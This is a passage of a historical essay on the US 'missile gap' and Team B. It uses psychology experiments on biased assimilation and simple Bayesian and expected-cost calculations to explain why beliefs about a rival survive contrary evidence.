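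His caution left most of the country unphotographed. In *Of myths and missiles*, the space historian Dwayne Day writes that the Air Force routinely argued that large numbers of missiles might be in whatever territory remained unexamined. The CIA had tried to narrow the search for bases to railway lines, because analysts thought the SS-6 was so big that the Soviets could move it only by rail. A U-2 flight in February 1960 found a new type of bomber but no missile site. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy doubted that they had deployed any.

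That spring an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many from a list that the Air Force had at first withheld. The group confirmed only the already known test range. It rated four other sites as possible and none as probable. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow used American experience to estimate what a force of 500 missiles would require. It might take up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and the signs of such an effort should have been hard to miss even from outside the country.

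The Air Force was right that there could be missiles in places not yet seen. But each place found empty should have lowered the likely number of missiles by a calculable amount. During 1960, the Air Force instead raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700, an increase that was not based on any discovery of missiles.

The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies partly because of its beliefs about Soviet intentions. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, accepted that the Soviets had no crash programme. But he objected to his colleagues' view that the Soviets probably wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or to strike first in an emergency. He believed they would settle for nothing less than decisive military superiority. That belief implied a high forecast, and photographs of empty forest could do little to change it.

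The forecasts also matched each service's budget interests. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American missiles and bombers, which the Air Force would operate, at some expense to the Army and Navy. The Air Force predicted the most Soviet missiles and the Army and Navy the fewest. The Arms Control Association cautions that nobody can be sure of the motives, and the officers may have been sincere. Budgets also can't explain the whole error, because the Army and Navy had an interest in low forecasts and still predicted 50 launchers for mid-1961, when the Soviets had four.

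Some of that error came from a Soviet decision that no American knew about. The agencies later inferred that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of the clumsy SS-6s and develop a smaller successor. Parkinson and Potter regard ignorance of this decision as the main flaw in the estimate of February 1960. The strongest evidence available was that the Soviets were still testing the SS-6, which wrongly suggested a larger deployment. American forecasters had made a similar error with the Bison, extrapolating from its production line when Soviet planners were moving on to another weapon.

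Secrecy also distorted what the public knew. Officials who disagreed with Eisenhower's defence policy leaked alarming forecasts, which newspapers and politicians amplified, while the reassuring U-2 photographs stayed classified. An ordinary newspaper reader in 1959 had heard from Khrushchev, senators allied with the Air Force and columnists such as Alsop, but had never heard of the U-2, and can hardly be blamed for believing in the gap.

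### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In October, he said on *Meet the Press* that the Soviets would be ahead "in those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s". Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that Kennedy won largely because he could exploit fears of a Soviet lead, and that his administration kept the myth of the gap alive to justify a military build-up.

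Historians disagree about whether Kennedy knew there was no missile gap. Reeves gives the harshest account in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. He writes that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap, and that Eisenhower told him so again the day before he took office. Early in February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters that any gap favoured the United States. When journalists asked Kennedy about this on 8 February, he said it would be "premature to reach a judgment", which Reeves calls a lie.

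Day agrees that Kennedy had been briefed. On 23 July 1960 Dulles briefed him at home for over two hours on world affairs, including Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Day does not think the briefing settles the matter, because nobody could yet rule out missiles in unphotographed parts of Siberia, and Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

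The CIA's own figures support Day's view. If Dulles gave Kennedy the current estimate that July, he described a Soviet force that would reach 140 to 200 launchers within a year. The agencies did not think the true number was four. In May 1961 they were still re-examining the evidence, and they had not finished lowering their estimates when Kennedy called a judgement premature. But Kennedy had heard that the experts were divided, and in public he spoke as though the alarming estimates were settled. He seems to have chosen the estimate that suited him from a range that honest people were still arguing over. That is a lesser fault than lying about a known fact, and much more common in politics.

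In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of how the belief in a missile gap had arisen. He probably would not have asked if he had known all along that there was no gap, though he may also have wanted a defence ready for his next campaign.

### How satellites ended the missile gap

Eisenhower had approved a CIA reconnaissance satellite, Corona, in February 1958. The first 13 attempts failed, but the fourteenth, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were coarse, but a satellite could pass over the whole country and had no pilot who could be captured and tried in Moscow, as Powers was.

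One success did not settle the argument. Bird and Bird point out that American intelligence was trying to prove a negative, the absence of missile bases across an enormous country, which required wide coverage. In December 1960, those who believed the Soviets had a large missile force were still arguing their case. Over the following months, satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were only just being built. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

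The agencies made their big cut in September, well before they had looked everywhere. In the text published by the State Department, they claimed good coverage of a little more than half of the territory where ICBM bases were most likely. Day dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late in 1961.

The photographs also gave the Air Force some support by showing that missiles could be in places where no one had looked. Of the five confirmed or possible ICBM bases that the agencies now listed, two were at sites nobody had suspected, near Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma. But there were very few missiles. Khrushchev's claims about Soviet rockets in general were better founded than his claims about ICBMs. The agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, so the missile threat to West Germany was real.

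In its dissent that September, the Air Force still gave higher figures than the other agencies, but it had cut its own forecasts sharply. A year earlier it had forecast 200 launchers for mid-1961, and now it put the number at about 50. Its forecast for mid-1963 had dropped from 700 to about 250. The evidence had led the Air Force to stop believing in a very large Soviet force. Even at the lower numbers, though, it still concluded that Soviet missiles were a "serious threat" to American nuclear forces at home, which the other agencies now denied.

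The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91. Most of the analysts in 1961 had been so wrong in 1960. Once they could see construction sites and time the work on them, they no longer had to guess what the Soviet leaders would think reasonable.

### The American build-up and the Soviet reply

The United States had its first operational ICBM, the Atlas D, in September 1959, four months before the Soviets put one on duty. According to the Arms Control Association, the number of deployed American ICBMs never fell below the Soviet number during the supposed gap. By the time Corona settled the question, the United States was well ahead and preparing to widen its lead considerably. Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two supplementary appropriations, which Preble says raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. John Gresham, a popular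 military historian, writes that the head of Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The country eventually built about a tenth of that number, still far more than the Soviets had in 1961.

It is uncertain how much this build-up influenced Soviet choices. An article published by the History News Network cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis as tracing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to Kennedy's posturing during and after the election. Soviet ICBM numbers then rose quickly. In a 1963 estimate printed by the State Department, the American agencies expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. That sequence fits a security dilemma, since the Americans armed against a Soviet force that did not yet exist, and the Soviets built that force after finding themselves far behind.

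The timing does not quite prove that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The American agencies believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs from the start, and Soviet engineers had probably begun urgent work on a more practical missile by about 1958, before Kennedy took office. Some of the Soviet build-up would surely have happened anyway. The American programme is more likely to have affected its eventual size, since Soviet leaders went on to match American deployments at a cost that American forecasters had not expected.

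## From 1962: why beliefs about a rival survive contrary evidence

When the US intelligence agencies cut their count of Soviet missile launchers in September 1961, the Air Force had the same satellite photographs but still counted at least twice as many. Around that time, political scientists and psychologists were beginning to study how people with the same evidence could disagree so much about a rival. The economist Kenneth Boulding (1959) had given them a starting point in *National images and international systems*, where he wrote that "it is always the image, not the truth, that immediately determines behavior", meaning that a government reacts to the hostility it sees in a rival, whether or not that hostility is real.

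### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

In *The belief system and national images*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1962) presented a case study of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, based on Dulles's public statements. Holsti used "belief system" to mean a person's complete view of the world, and "image" to mean one part of it, such as a picture of the Soviet Union. In the statements, Dulles judged the Soviets to be more hostile when he thought they were stronger and more successful, but his general opinion of them stayed low throughout. When they behaved better, he concluded that they were in difficulty.

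Scholars call this pattern the inherent bad faith model. Someone who holds it presumes that the rival is implacably hostile, and treats friendly acts as propaganda or signs of weakness, or ignores them. When friendly acts are read as weakness, they suggest that pressure is working and should continue. Israel's early view of the Palestine Liberation Organization is another standard example of the model.

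The model fits part of what happened over Austria in 1955. The Soviet Union had kept troops there since the war and had stalled for eight years over a treaty to end the occupation. That spring it offered to leave if Austria became neutral. According to *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* (Bischof, 1992), this was the first substantial Soviet concession to the West in Europe since 1945, and it risked weakening Moscow's hold on its satellites. Officials in Washington linked the offer to Soviet weakness. Eisenhower called it a "gambit" with Germany as "the real target", and he may have been right, since Austria's example could make neutrality more appealing for Germany. But deep suspicion of the Soviets did not stop him or Dulles from accepting a good offer. Dulles demanded and got authority to negotiate, and the treaty went through.

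Ullrich's doctoral thesis, *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Public statements may also make a statesman seem more rigid than he is, because a Secretary of State trying to hold an alliance together has reasons to sound sterner than he feels.

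### Why careful people are slow to change their minds

Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, set out 14 hypotheses about how statesmen misread other states, and expanded the argument into a book in 1976. He mainly argued that decision-makers fit new information into the images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the image. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to recognise these cards and often took them for normal ones at first, but after spotting one they identified others much faster.

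Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. No theory accounts for every fact, and a scientist who gave up a good theory at each odd result would make no progress. But this caution sometimes leads scientists to dismiss correct observations. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, decided that he had made a mistake, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. A statesman has another reason to distrust a surprising observation, because the rival may be trying to deceive him.

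Jervis's most awkward example is Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler in the 1930s. Like the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence into his existing beliefs instead of considering with an open mind whose theory each German move best supported. If Jervis is right about this, we cannot tell whom to believe by watching how people handle evidence, because a stubborn person may have started from the correct view.

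Jervis thought that statesmen more often hold on to an established view for too long than drop it too soon, and that they tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He believed there were more cases of leaders wrongly suspecting a plot than of leaders being lulled by an aggressor. This was an impression from history rather than a count, so, like any argument from famous cases, it may rest on unrepresentative examples.

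Statesmen also see a rival as more united and better coordinated than it is. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders. Officials know how much confusion goes into their own government's decisions, but they see only the results of a foreign government's decisions and look for the plan behind them.

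Another of Jervis's hypotheses may help explain why Dulles changed his mind when he did. It holds that contrary information is less likely to change people's beliefs if it arrives bit by bit than if a lot of it arrives at once, because they can explain away each small piece. Between 1953 and 1955 the changes in Soviet policy came one at a time. Then, in February 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a long speech to a Communist Party congress. The dates fit the hypothesis, though they do not prove that the speech changed minds in Washington.

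People must also notice evidence before it can change their minds. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders rely on vivid information, above all their personal impressions of foreign leaders they have met, while intelligence agencies focus on military capabilities, which they have the staff and training to count. If so, both groups could give little weight to an undramatic concession, even one that required a major sacrifice from the rival.

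### An experiment with the death penalty

Historical cases rarely show whether a belief survived because of how people think or because the evidence was poor, but psychologists can control the evidence in experiments. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the same mixed findings on capital punishment to 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong and consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. They chose the 48 from 151 students they had surveyed.

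Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had invented. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. One method was to compare neighbouring states, and the other was to follow murder rates over time. The psychologists varied which method went with which finding, so a student's preference for one method could not explain the results.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the figures. The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the one that found none, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. The same evidence had apparently driven the two groups apart, as supporters reported at the end that they had moved 1.5 points further towards capital punishment and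 opponents reported moving 1.7 points further away from it.

The students first saw only a card stating each study's result, and both groups moved towards the death penalty after the favourable result and away from it after the unfavourable one. They diverged only after reading about the methods, the criticisms and the researchers' replies. The detail seems to have helped them explain away a result they disliked. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports something similar from two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. This is worrying for intelligence work, where the experts have more detail than anyone else.

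Some later writers went further and claimed that contrary evidence usually strengthens people's beliefs, which they called the backfire effect. The 1979 experiment could not show this, because all 48 students saw both studies and there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated it in 2014 with 118 people online and got much the same ratings. They also randomly assigned other participants to see different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Their views moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on.

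Guess and Coppock found the same in an experiment on the minimum wage. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and earlier opinions, they estimated that a full dose of argument against an increase lowered the minimum wage Democrats wanted by about $1.40 an hour and the one Republicans wanted by about $1. In a third experiment, on gun control, they found one faint sign of backfire among people who thought the issue unimportant, but it was no longer statistically significant after a standard correction.

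The original result also relied partly on students' own estimates of how far their views had moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and found polarization in such reports. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's opinions before and after they saw the evidence has found it. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

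People judge unwelcome evidence harshly, but they usually still change their minds a little. Their beliefs about facts seem to change more than their views on policy. Among participants with moderate views on the death penalty, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but support for the penalty by only 0.13. By analogy, a senator might accept that the Soviets have fewer missiles than he thought and still want nearly as many American ones. The participants had no career or public reputation at stake, so a general or a minister may well change their views less than they did.

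To reduce the bias, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that people deliberately consider how the opposite of their belief could be true. Jervis had already suggested that governments assign someone to do this, preferably a person who really holds the unpopular view. In his example, from the Cuban missile crisis, some Soviet ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. He thought only an analyst out to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to see that the cargo was probably missiles.

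### How far an empty photograph should move a belief

Calling someone stubborn implies that they should have moved further. Probability theory gives a way to work out how far. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 should lower belief, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

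Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a missile base. If the base exists, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the country, and a photograph of the right place would show it. Aircraft photograph 20% of the territory and find nothing. The chance of finding nothing was 80% if there is a base and 100% if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. The odds fall from 1 to 0.8, and the analyst's belief should fall to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%. An analyst who hardly changes his mind at this point is therefore behaving correctly. But if the aircraft photograph 90% of the territory and still find nothing, the ratio is 0.1 and belief should fall to 9%.

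A large claimed threat is also easier to refute than a small one. If the rival supposedly has five bases, placed independently, the chance that photographs of 20% of the country would miss all five is only about 33%, and belief should fall to 25% if they show none. In 1960, when U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, the absence of missiles in the photographs was weak evidence against a few launchers but much better evidence against hundreds.

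A believer can answer that the missiles are hidden. If the concealment is certain to work, an empty photograph is just as likely with missiles as without them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and belief stays at 50% no matter how much of the country the aircraft cover. In a middle case, the rival has an even chance of hiding the base. The table gives the analyst's belief in each case, starting from 50%.

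| Share photographed, nothing found | No concealment | Even chance of concealment | Certain concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 35% | 50% |

In the middle case, the analyst's reasoning is easy to mistake for stubbornness. Before any photographs, he gave a 25% chance to a hidden base and 25% to an exposed one. After 90% coverage, the chance of a hidden base has risen to 32%, while the chance of any base has fallen to 35%. He can reasonably say that if there is a base, it is almost certainly hidden, but he must also admit that there is probably no base.

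"They are hidden" is a fair answer if there is separate evidence that the rival hides things of this kind and size. The Soviet Union was secretive, and satellites did find missile bases where nobody had expected them. The answer is much less fair if the only evidence for concealment is that no one has found anything. A believer who would treat a sighting as proof of the missiles must also count a failed search as some evidence against them, if the search could have found them.

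Jervis recommended that decision-makers work out before events happen what would count for and against their theories. A believer who says in advance that the missiles are hidden from cameras, but that intercepted radio signals should reveal their crews, has made a testable claim. The belief becomes untestable if the believer explains each failed search by adding a new form of concealment.

The same reasoning applies to intentions. Until March 1939 Hitler had demanded control only of areas where ethnic Germans lived. As Jervis points out, that was consistent with both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. His seizure of the Czech lands did not fit the more limited aim, and many appeasers changed their minds. A friendly act is stronger evidence of good intentions when a hostile state would have been less likely to do the same. A hostile state could easily give a warm speech,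 so a speech is weak evidence. The Soviet withdrawal from Austria was better evidence because it meant giving up territory and taking risks elsewhere in Eastern Europe, even if Moscow was also thinking of Germany.

### Acting on a threat that is probably not there

A government can think a threat unlikely and still be right to prepare for it. Let p be the probability of the threat, L the loss if the threat is real and the government has done nothing, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent the loss. The precaution is worth taking, on average, if p × L is greater than C. In an invented example where p is 5%, L is 100 and C is 2, the expected loss is 5, so it is worth spending 2 to avoid it, even though there is a 95% chance that the precaution will prove unnecessary.

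General Groves reasoned similarly in 1944, when he thought a German atomic bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out. Continued preparation therefore does not prove that a belief has survived the evidence against it. But preparations should still respond to evidence. If p falls to 1% in the example, the expected loss falls to 1 and the precaution is no longer worth its cost. Officials are also tempted to exaggerate, because it is hard to win a large budget by citing a one in twenty chance, and a sound case for precaution can then become a false claim about the rival.

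The calculation so far assumes that the rival does not react. Suppose the precaution adds a 10% chance of an arms race that costs 40. That adds an expected cost of 4, bringing the total to 6. The expected loss from doing nothing is 5, so the precaution is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the added chance of a race were below 7.5%, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. People who agree about the rival's weapons can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

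Jervis made the same comparison in words. He wrote that decision-makers may think the expected loss from an unnecessary arms race is smaller than the expected loss from trusting a hostile state, and he did not say they would be wrong. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any spending. But an arms race can also end in catastrophe, so the same reasoning can count against the spending.

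The reaction in this example is called the security dilemma. The rival sees the new weapons but not the fear behind them, and its own build-up then makes that fear seem justified, even if neither state wants a war. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whom Jervis quotes, observed that because a rival cannot see inside your mind, he "can never have the same assurance of your intentions" as you have.

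Statesmen find this hard to keep in mind because they do not see themselves as threatening. In 1907 Sir Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, wrote that to a foreigner reading British newspapers the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe". Few of his countrymen agreed. Jervis also suggested that when a rival does something unwelcome, people attribute it to the rival's own motives and overlook that it may be reacting to them. But aggressors and frightened states can both be expected to build up arms, so the likelihood ratio of a build-up is often close to 1, even though it feels like proof of aggressive intent.

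The security dilemma does not explain every rivalry. Jervis criticised scholars who explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear, because they assumed with little evidence that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep what it had. If a rival is an aggressor, restraint may encourage it and weapons may deter it. He argued that believers in the spiral and believers in deterrence held much the same general views about international politics but disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted.

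### Who gains from alarm

Some people have an interest in keeping a threat narrative going. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of great powers that expanded too far, gives the best-known general account. The benefits of arms and expansion go to small groups, such as a branch of the armed forces or an industry, which organise to secure them. The costs are spread across everyone else, so each taxpayer pays too little to organise against them. The small groups also back each other's projects, and the country may end up with more commitments than any one group wanted. They justify these commitments with claims about the rival, which politicians may come to believe after repeating them for long enough.

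The interest need not be financial. Allen Dulles argued that the CIA could judge evidence fairly because it made no policy and was "married to no particular military hardware". Jervis replied that the CIA would lose its special place in government if secret operations were no longer vital to national security, and that it therefore tended to see a world in which they were vital. He advised governments not to let an organisation's main task or identity depend on a particular picture of a rival.

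Domestic politics can also keep leaders hostile when they might prefer not to be. Richter (1992), writing as the Cold War ended, argued that theories based on the division of power between two superpowers explained why each concentrated on the other, but "only go so far" in explaining why their self-destructive behaviour lasted so long. He looked for the rest of the explanation in the two countries' domestic politics, where leaders feared seeming weak.

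In a democracy, open debate ought to correct exaggerated claims, since opponents and journalists have strong reasons to expose them. Kaufmann argues that this often fails in foreign policy because the government has an advantage in the debate. It holds most of the secret information and can choose what to release, whereas outsiders can work out the effects of a tax bill themselves. The public also tends to trust a president more than his critics on national security, and newspapers and opposition parties may not challenge his claims forcefully.

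Interests can also lead people to play down a threat, since exporters may want calm relations with a rival and finance ministers want smaller armies. Nor do interests explain every error, since even the Army and Navy overestimated Soviet missiles. An official's interest in a claim does not make it false, but it is a reason to check his evidence more carefully.

### The realist reply

Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will protect them, can accept most of the psychology and still defend suspicion. John Mearsheimer and others have argued that no government can know for certain what another country's leaders intend, and that a peaceful government may give way to an aggressive one. Because weapons take years to build, a state that waits for proof of hostility may get it too late, so it should plan around what a rival could do.

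This is a strong argument for precaution, and it explains why a government might reasonably ignore friendly signals. But it doesn't justify the stronger claims usually made in threat narratives. If nobody can know a rival's intentions, nobody can know that it is bent on dominance or sure to exploit restraint. A consistent realist would say that the rival might seek dominance or exploit restraint, and would then have to weigh the downsides of guarding against this, including the rival's response, which some realists take very seriously.

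Evidence cannot prove a rival's intentions, but it can make one view of them much more likely than another, as it did in March 1939. It is therefore also an overstatement to say that intentions cannot be verified. Intentions can also change for the better. Jervis notes that for at least ten years after Bismarck's Prussia defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen believed he was planning further aggression. His main aim by then was to protect what Germany already had, but his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war, and other governments still judged him by the earlier ones.

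## 1974–1992: Soviet plans, overestimated and underestimated

The missile gap convinced many people who followed American defence policy that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet strength. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, set out to show that the Pentagon had understated it for most of the time since.

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that Secretaries of Defense had made in their annual statements since 1962. He compared each prediction with the number the Soviets had in service on the predicted date. Most predictions gave a low and a high figure, and even the high figure reached the true number only nine times. The table shows the average prediction as a share of the actual force.

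| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Low figure | Middle | High figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 53% | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 85% | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 67% | 77% | 87% |

These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles counted in the forecasts already existed or were under construction. Wohlstetter roughly corrected for this and found that the Soviets had added about three times as many new ICBMs as in the middle forecast, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

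His article used the Secretaries' statements rather than the intelligence estimates, partly because the statements were more precise, although later writers often describe it as an attack on the CIA's record. Still, the intelligence agencies had presumably done no better, because one Secretary had assured Congress that the top of his range was higher than anything in the national estimates.

Wohlstetter was right about the 1960s. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA history, reports that the Soviet ICBM force stood at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965 and reached about 1,450 in 1971. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a magazine that he saw no sign of the Soviets trying to match the American force. But the 51 predictions are weaker evidence than the number suggests. They are repeated guesses by a few officials about the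 same build-up, so an official who misread it once would be wrong many times. Wohlstetter also started his count just after the missile gap, when the agencies had badly overestimated the Soviet force.

Even during the missile gap, the agencies had overestimated only the missiles that could reach America. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, the kind aimed mainly at Europe. Garthoff gives the eventual total as 709. He attributes the error to the agencies' assumption that Soviet planners ranked their targets as Americans did, even though American and allied nuclear forces in Europe were close to the Soviet Union.

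Wohlstetter had two explanations for the low forecasts. Officials embarrassed by the missile gap had made the opposite mistake, and many of them believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter anyone and assumed the Soviets did too. He was also scathing about critics who kept accusing the Pentagon of exaggeration while the Soviet force grew, comparing them to the Millerites, an American sect that gained followers after its prediction that the world would end in 1844 failed. This is a little unfair to ordinary newspaper readers, because the exact forecasts had been secret, but he was right that enough had been public to raise doubts about the charge of exaggeration.

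None of this showed why the Soviets wanted the missiles. Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 without disputing the figures. According to his grandson's account, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), he likened the two countries to apes on a treadmill and thought a numerical lead in nuclear weapons was worthless. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes and see whether the Soviets did the same. Whether that would have worked depended on Soviet intentions, which the US government asked a group of outsiders to reassess in 1976.

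### The choosing of Team B

The outsiders were brought in at the urging of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent citizens who thought the national estimates too mild. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that a second group analyse the same secret data as the intelligence agencies. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the idea off. The board asked again in April 1976, and the new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) records that board members took an active part in choosing the analysts.

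Two of the three groups dealt with technical matters, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the committee thought their exchanges with the agencies useful. The third studied Soviet objectives and is the one people now mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. His colleagues included two retired generals, and his advisers included Paul Nitze, who had been warning of Soviet power since 1950, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official.

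Their report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that their task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates implied. It also states that the organisers deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view" than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

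This comes close to Jervis's advice that someone who really holds an unpopular view should argue for it. Such an advocate is useful if someone impartial then hears both sides. But nobody appointed a team to argue that the estimates were too alarming, and the agencies sent rather junior analysts to debate famous men. The Senate Select Committee approved of outside reviews in general but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to get a bleaker estimate. The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

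### Mirror-imaging as a charge against the CIA

Team B mainly accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will act as one's own side does. Compton had been too fearful in 1942 because he assumed that German scientists would act as his own did. Team B argued that the same habit was now making the agencies too calm about Soviet plans.

According to Team B's report, the agencies got their information from satellites and listening posts, which could measure missiles but could not record what Soviet leaders wanted. Analysts needed some idea of the missiles' purpose to interpret them, and they had assumed, without noticing, that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Most Americans thought a nuclear war would be suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter one. Americans resented military spending, so the analysts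 expected Soviet leaders to cut theirs once they felt safe. Team B thought that Soviet military writings and speeches, which the agencies had neglected, suggested that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Officials who reviewed the report for the CIA's director in February 1977 partly agreed. In a draft released as *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging on the most important question. The estimates had assumed the Soviets would settle for rough equality. But Soviet writings already available showed that the military had considered a doctrine of simple deterrence under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. On other matters, such as anti-submarine warfare, the reviewers found the analysts had reached their conclusions by ordinary analysis. They also thought Team B's own picture of Soviet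 aims was "asserted, not documented".

That picture resembled the inherent bad faith model that Ole Holsti had found in John Foster Dulles. Team B conceded that the Soviets had usually been cautious and had backed away from confrontations with the United States, but it attributed this to weakness and expected it to end as they grew stronger. It took threatening speeches to Soviet audiences as statements of real policy, and assumed that reassuring remarks made privately to Westerners were meant to influence opinion abroad. Each judgement had some basis, since Soviet officials did lie to foreigners. But together they meant that a Soviet leader who wanted only security had almost no way to show it.

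If weakness explained Soviet caution, a stronger Soviet Union should have taken more risks, and that prediction, at least, could be checked. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, as Team B might have expected. But two years later, as opposition to communist rule spread in Poland, Soviet leaders decided against sending in their army and left the Polish government to impose martial law.

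### Backfire bombers and silent submarines

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber that could easily reach Western Europe and China. Whether it could usefully attack the United States depended on its range, which American analysts disputed, and on whether tanker aircraft refuelled it on the way. In 1976 the Soviets had a little over 20 in their long-range bomber force. Team B expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". In 2003 the journalist Fareed Zakaria put the actual number in 1984 at 235.

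To reach 500 in time, Soviet factories would have had to build more than 60 a year. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, assured President Carter that they would build no more than 30 a year, and a total of 235 suggests that they kept roughly to that rate. The forecast was too high by a factor of about two, an error no larger than that of many official forecasts of the 1960s that were too low.

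Team B's view of the bomber's purpose held up less well, as the Soviets eventually deployed the Backfire for missions in Europe and Asia. Team B had listed the evidence that the aircraft was meant for those regions: there were few tankers, the crews had done little practice in refuelling, and the bases were in the wrong places for attacks on America. But it weighed this evidence against the number of aircraft it expected. The Soviets were also building a smaller bomber for use against NATO, and Team B argued that the two types together "would appear excessive" for targets near home. They would appear so only to someone who thought those targets mattered less than American ones. The agencies had also repeatedly underestimated how much those targets mattered to Moscow. Garthoff attributes this largely to a kind of mirror-imaging that critics of mirror-imaging had not recognised.

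Team B also argued that the Soviets could refuel the Backfire and send it against American targets, because the US Air Force planned to use its own medium bomber, the FB-111, in the same way against Soviet targets. Team B was right about the capability, but it was drawing an inference from American practice, which it criticised the CIA for doing.

Team B's passage about submarines has become notorious. The United States counted on its missile submarines surviving a Soviet attack, because nobody could reliably find them in the open ocean. Navies normally search for submarines by sound, but the Soviets had been spending heavily since the mid-1960s on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic field. The 1975 national estimate gave these efforts "little potential" for success within ten years. In view of this spending, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this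 time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems".

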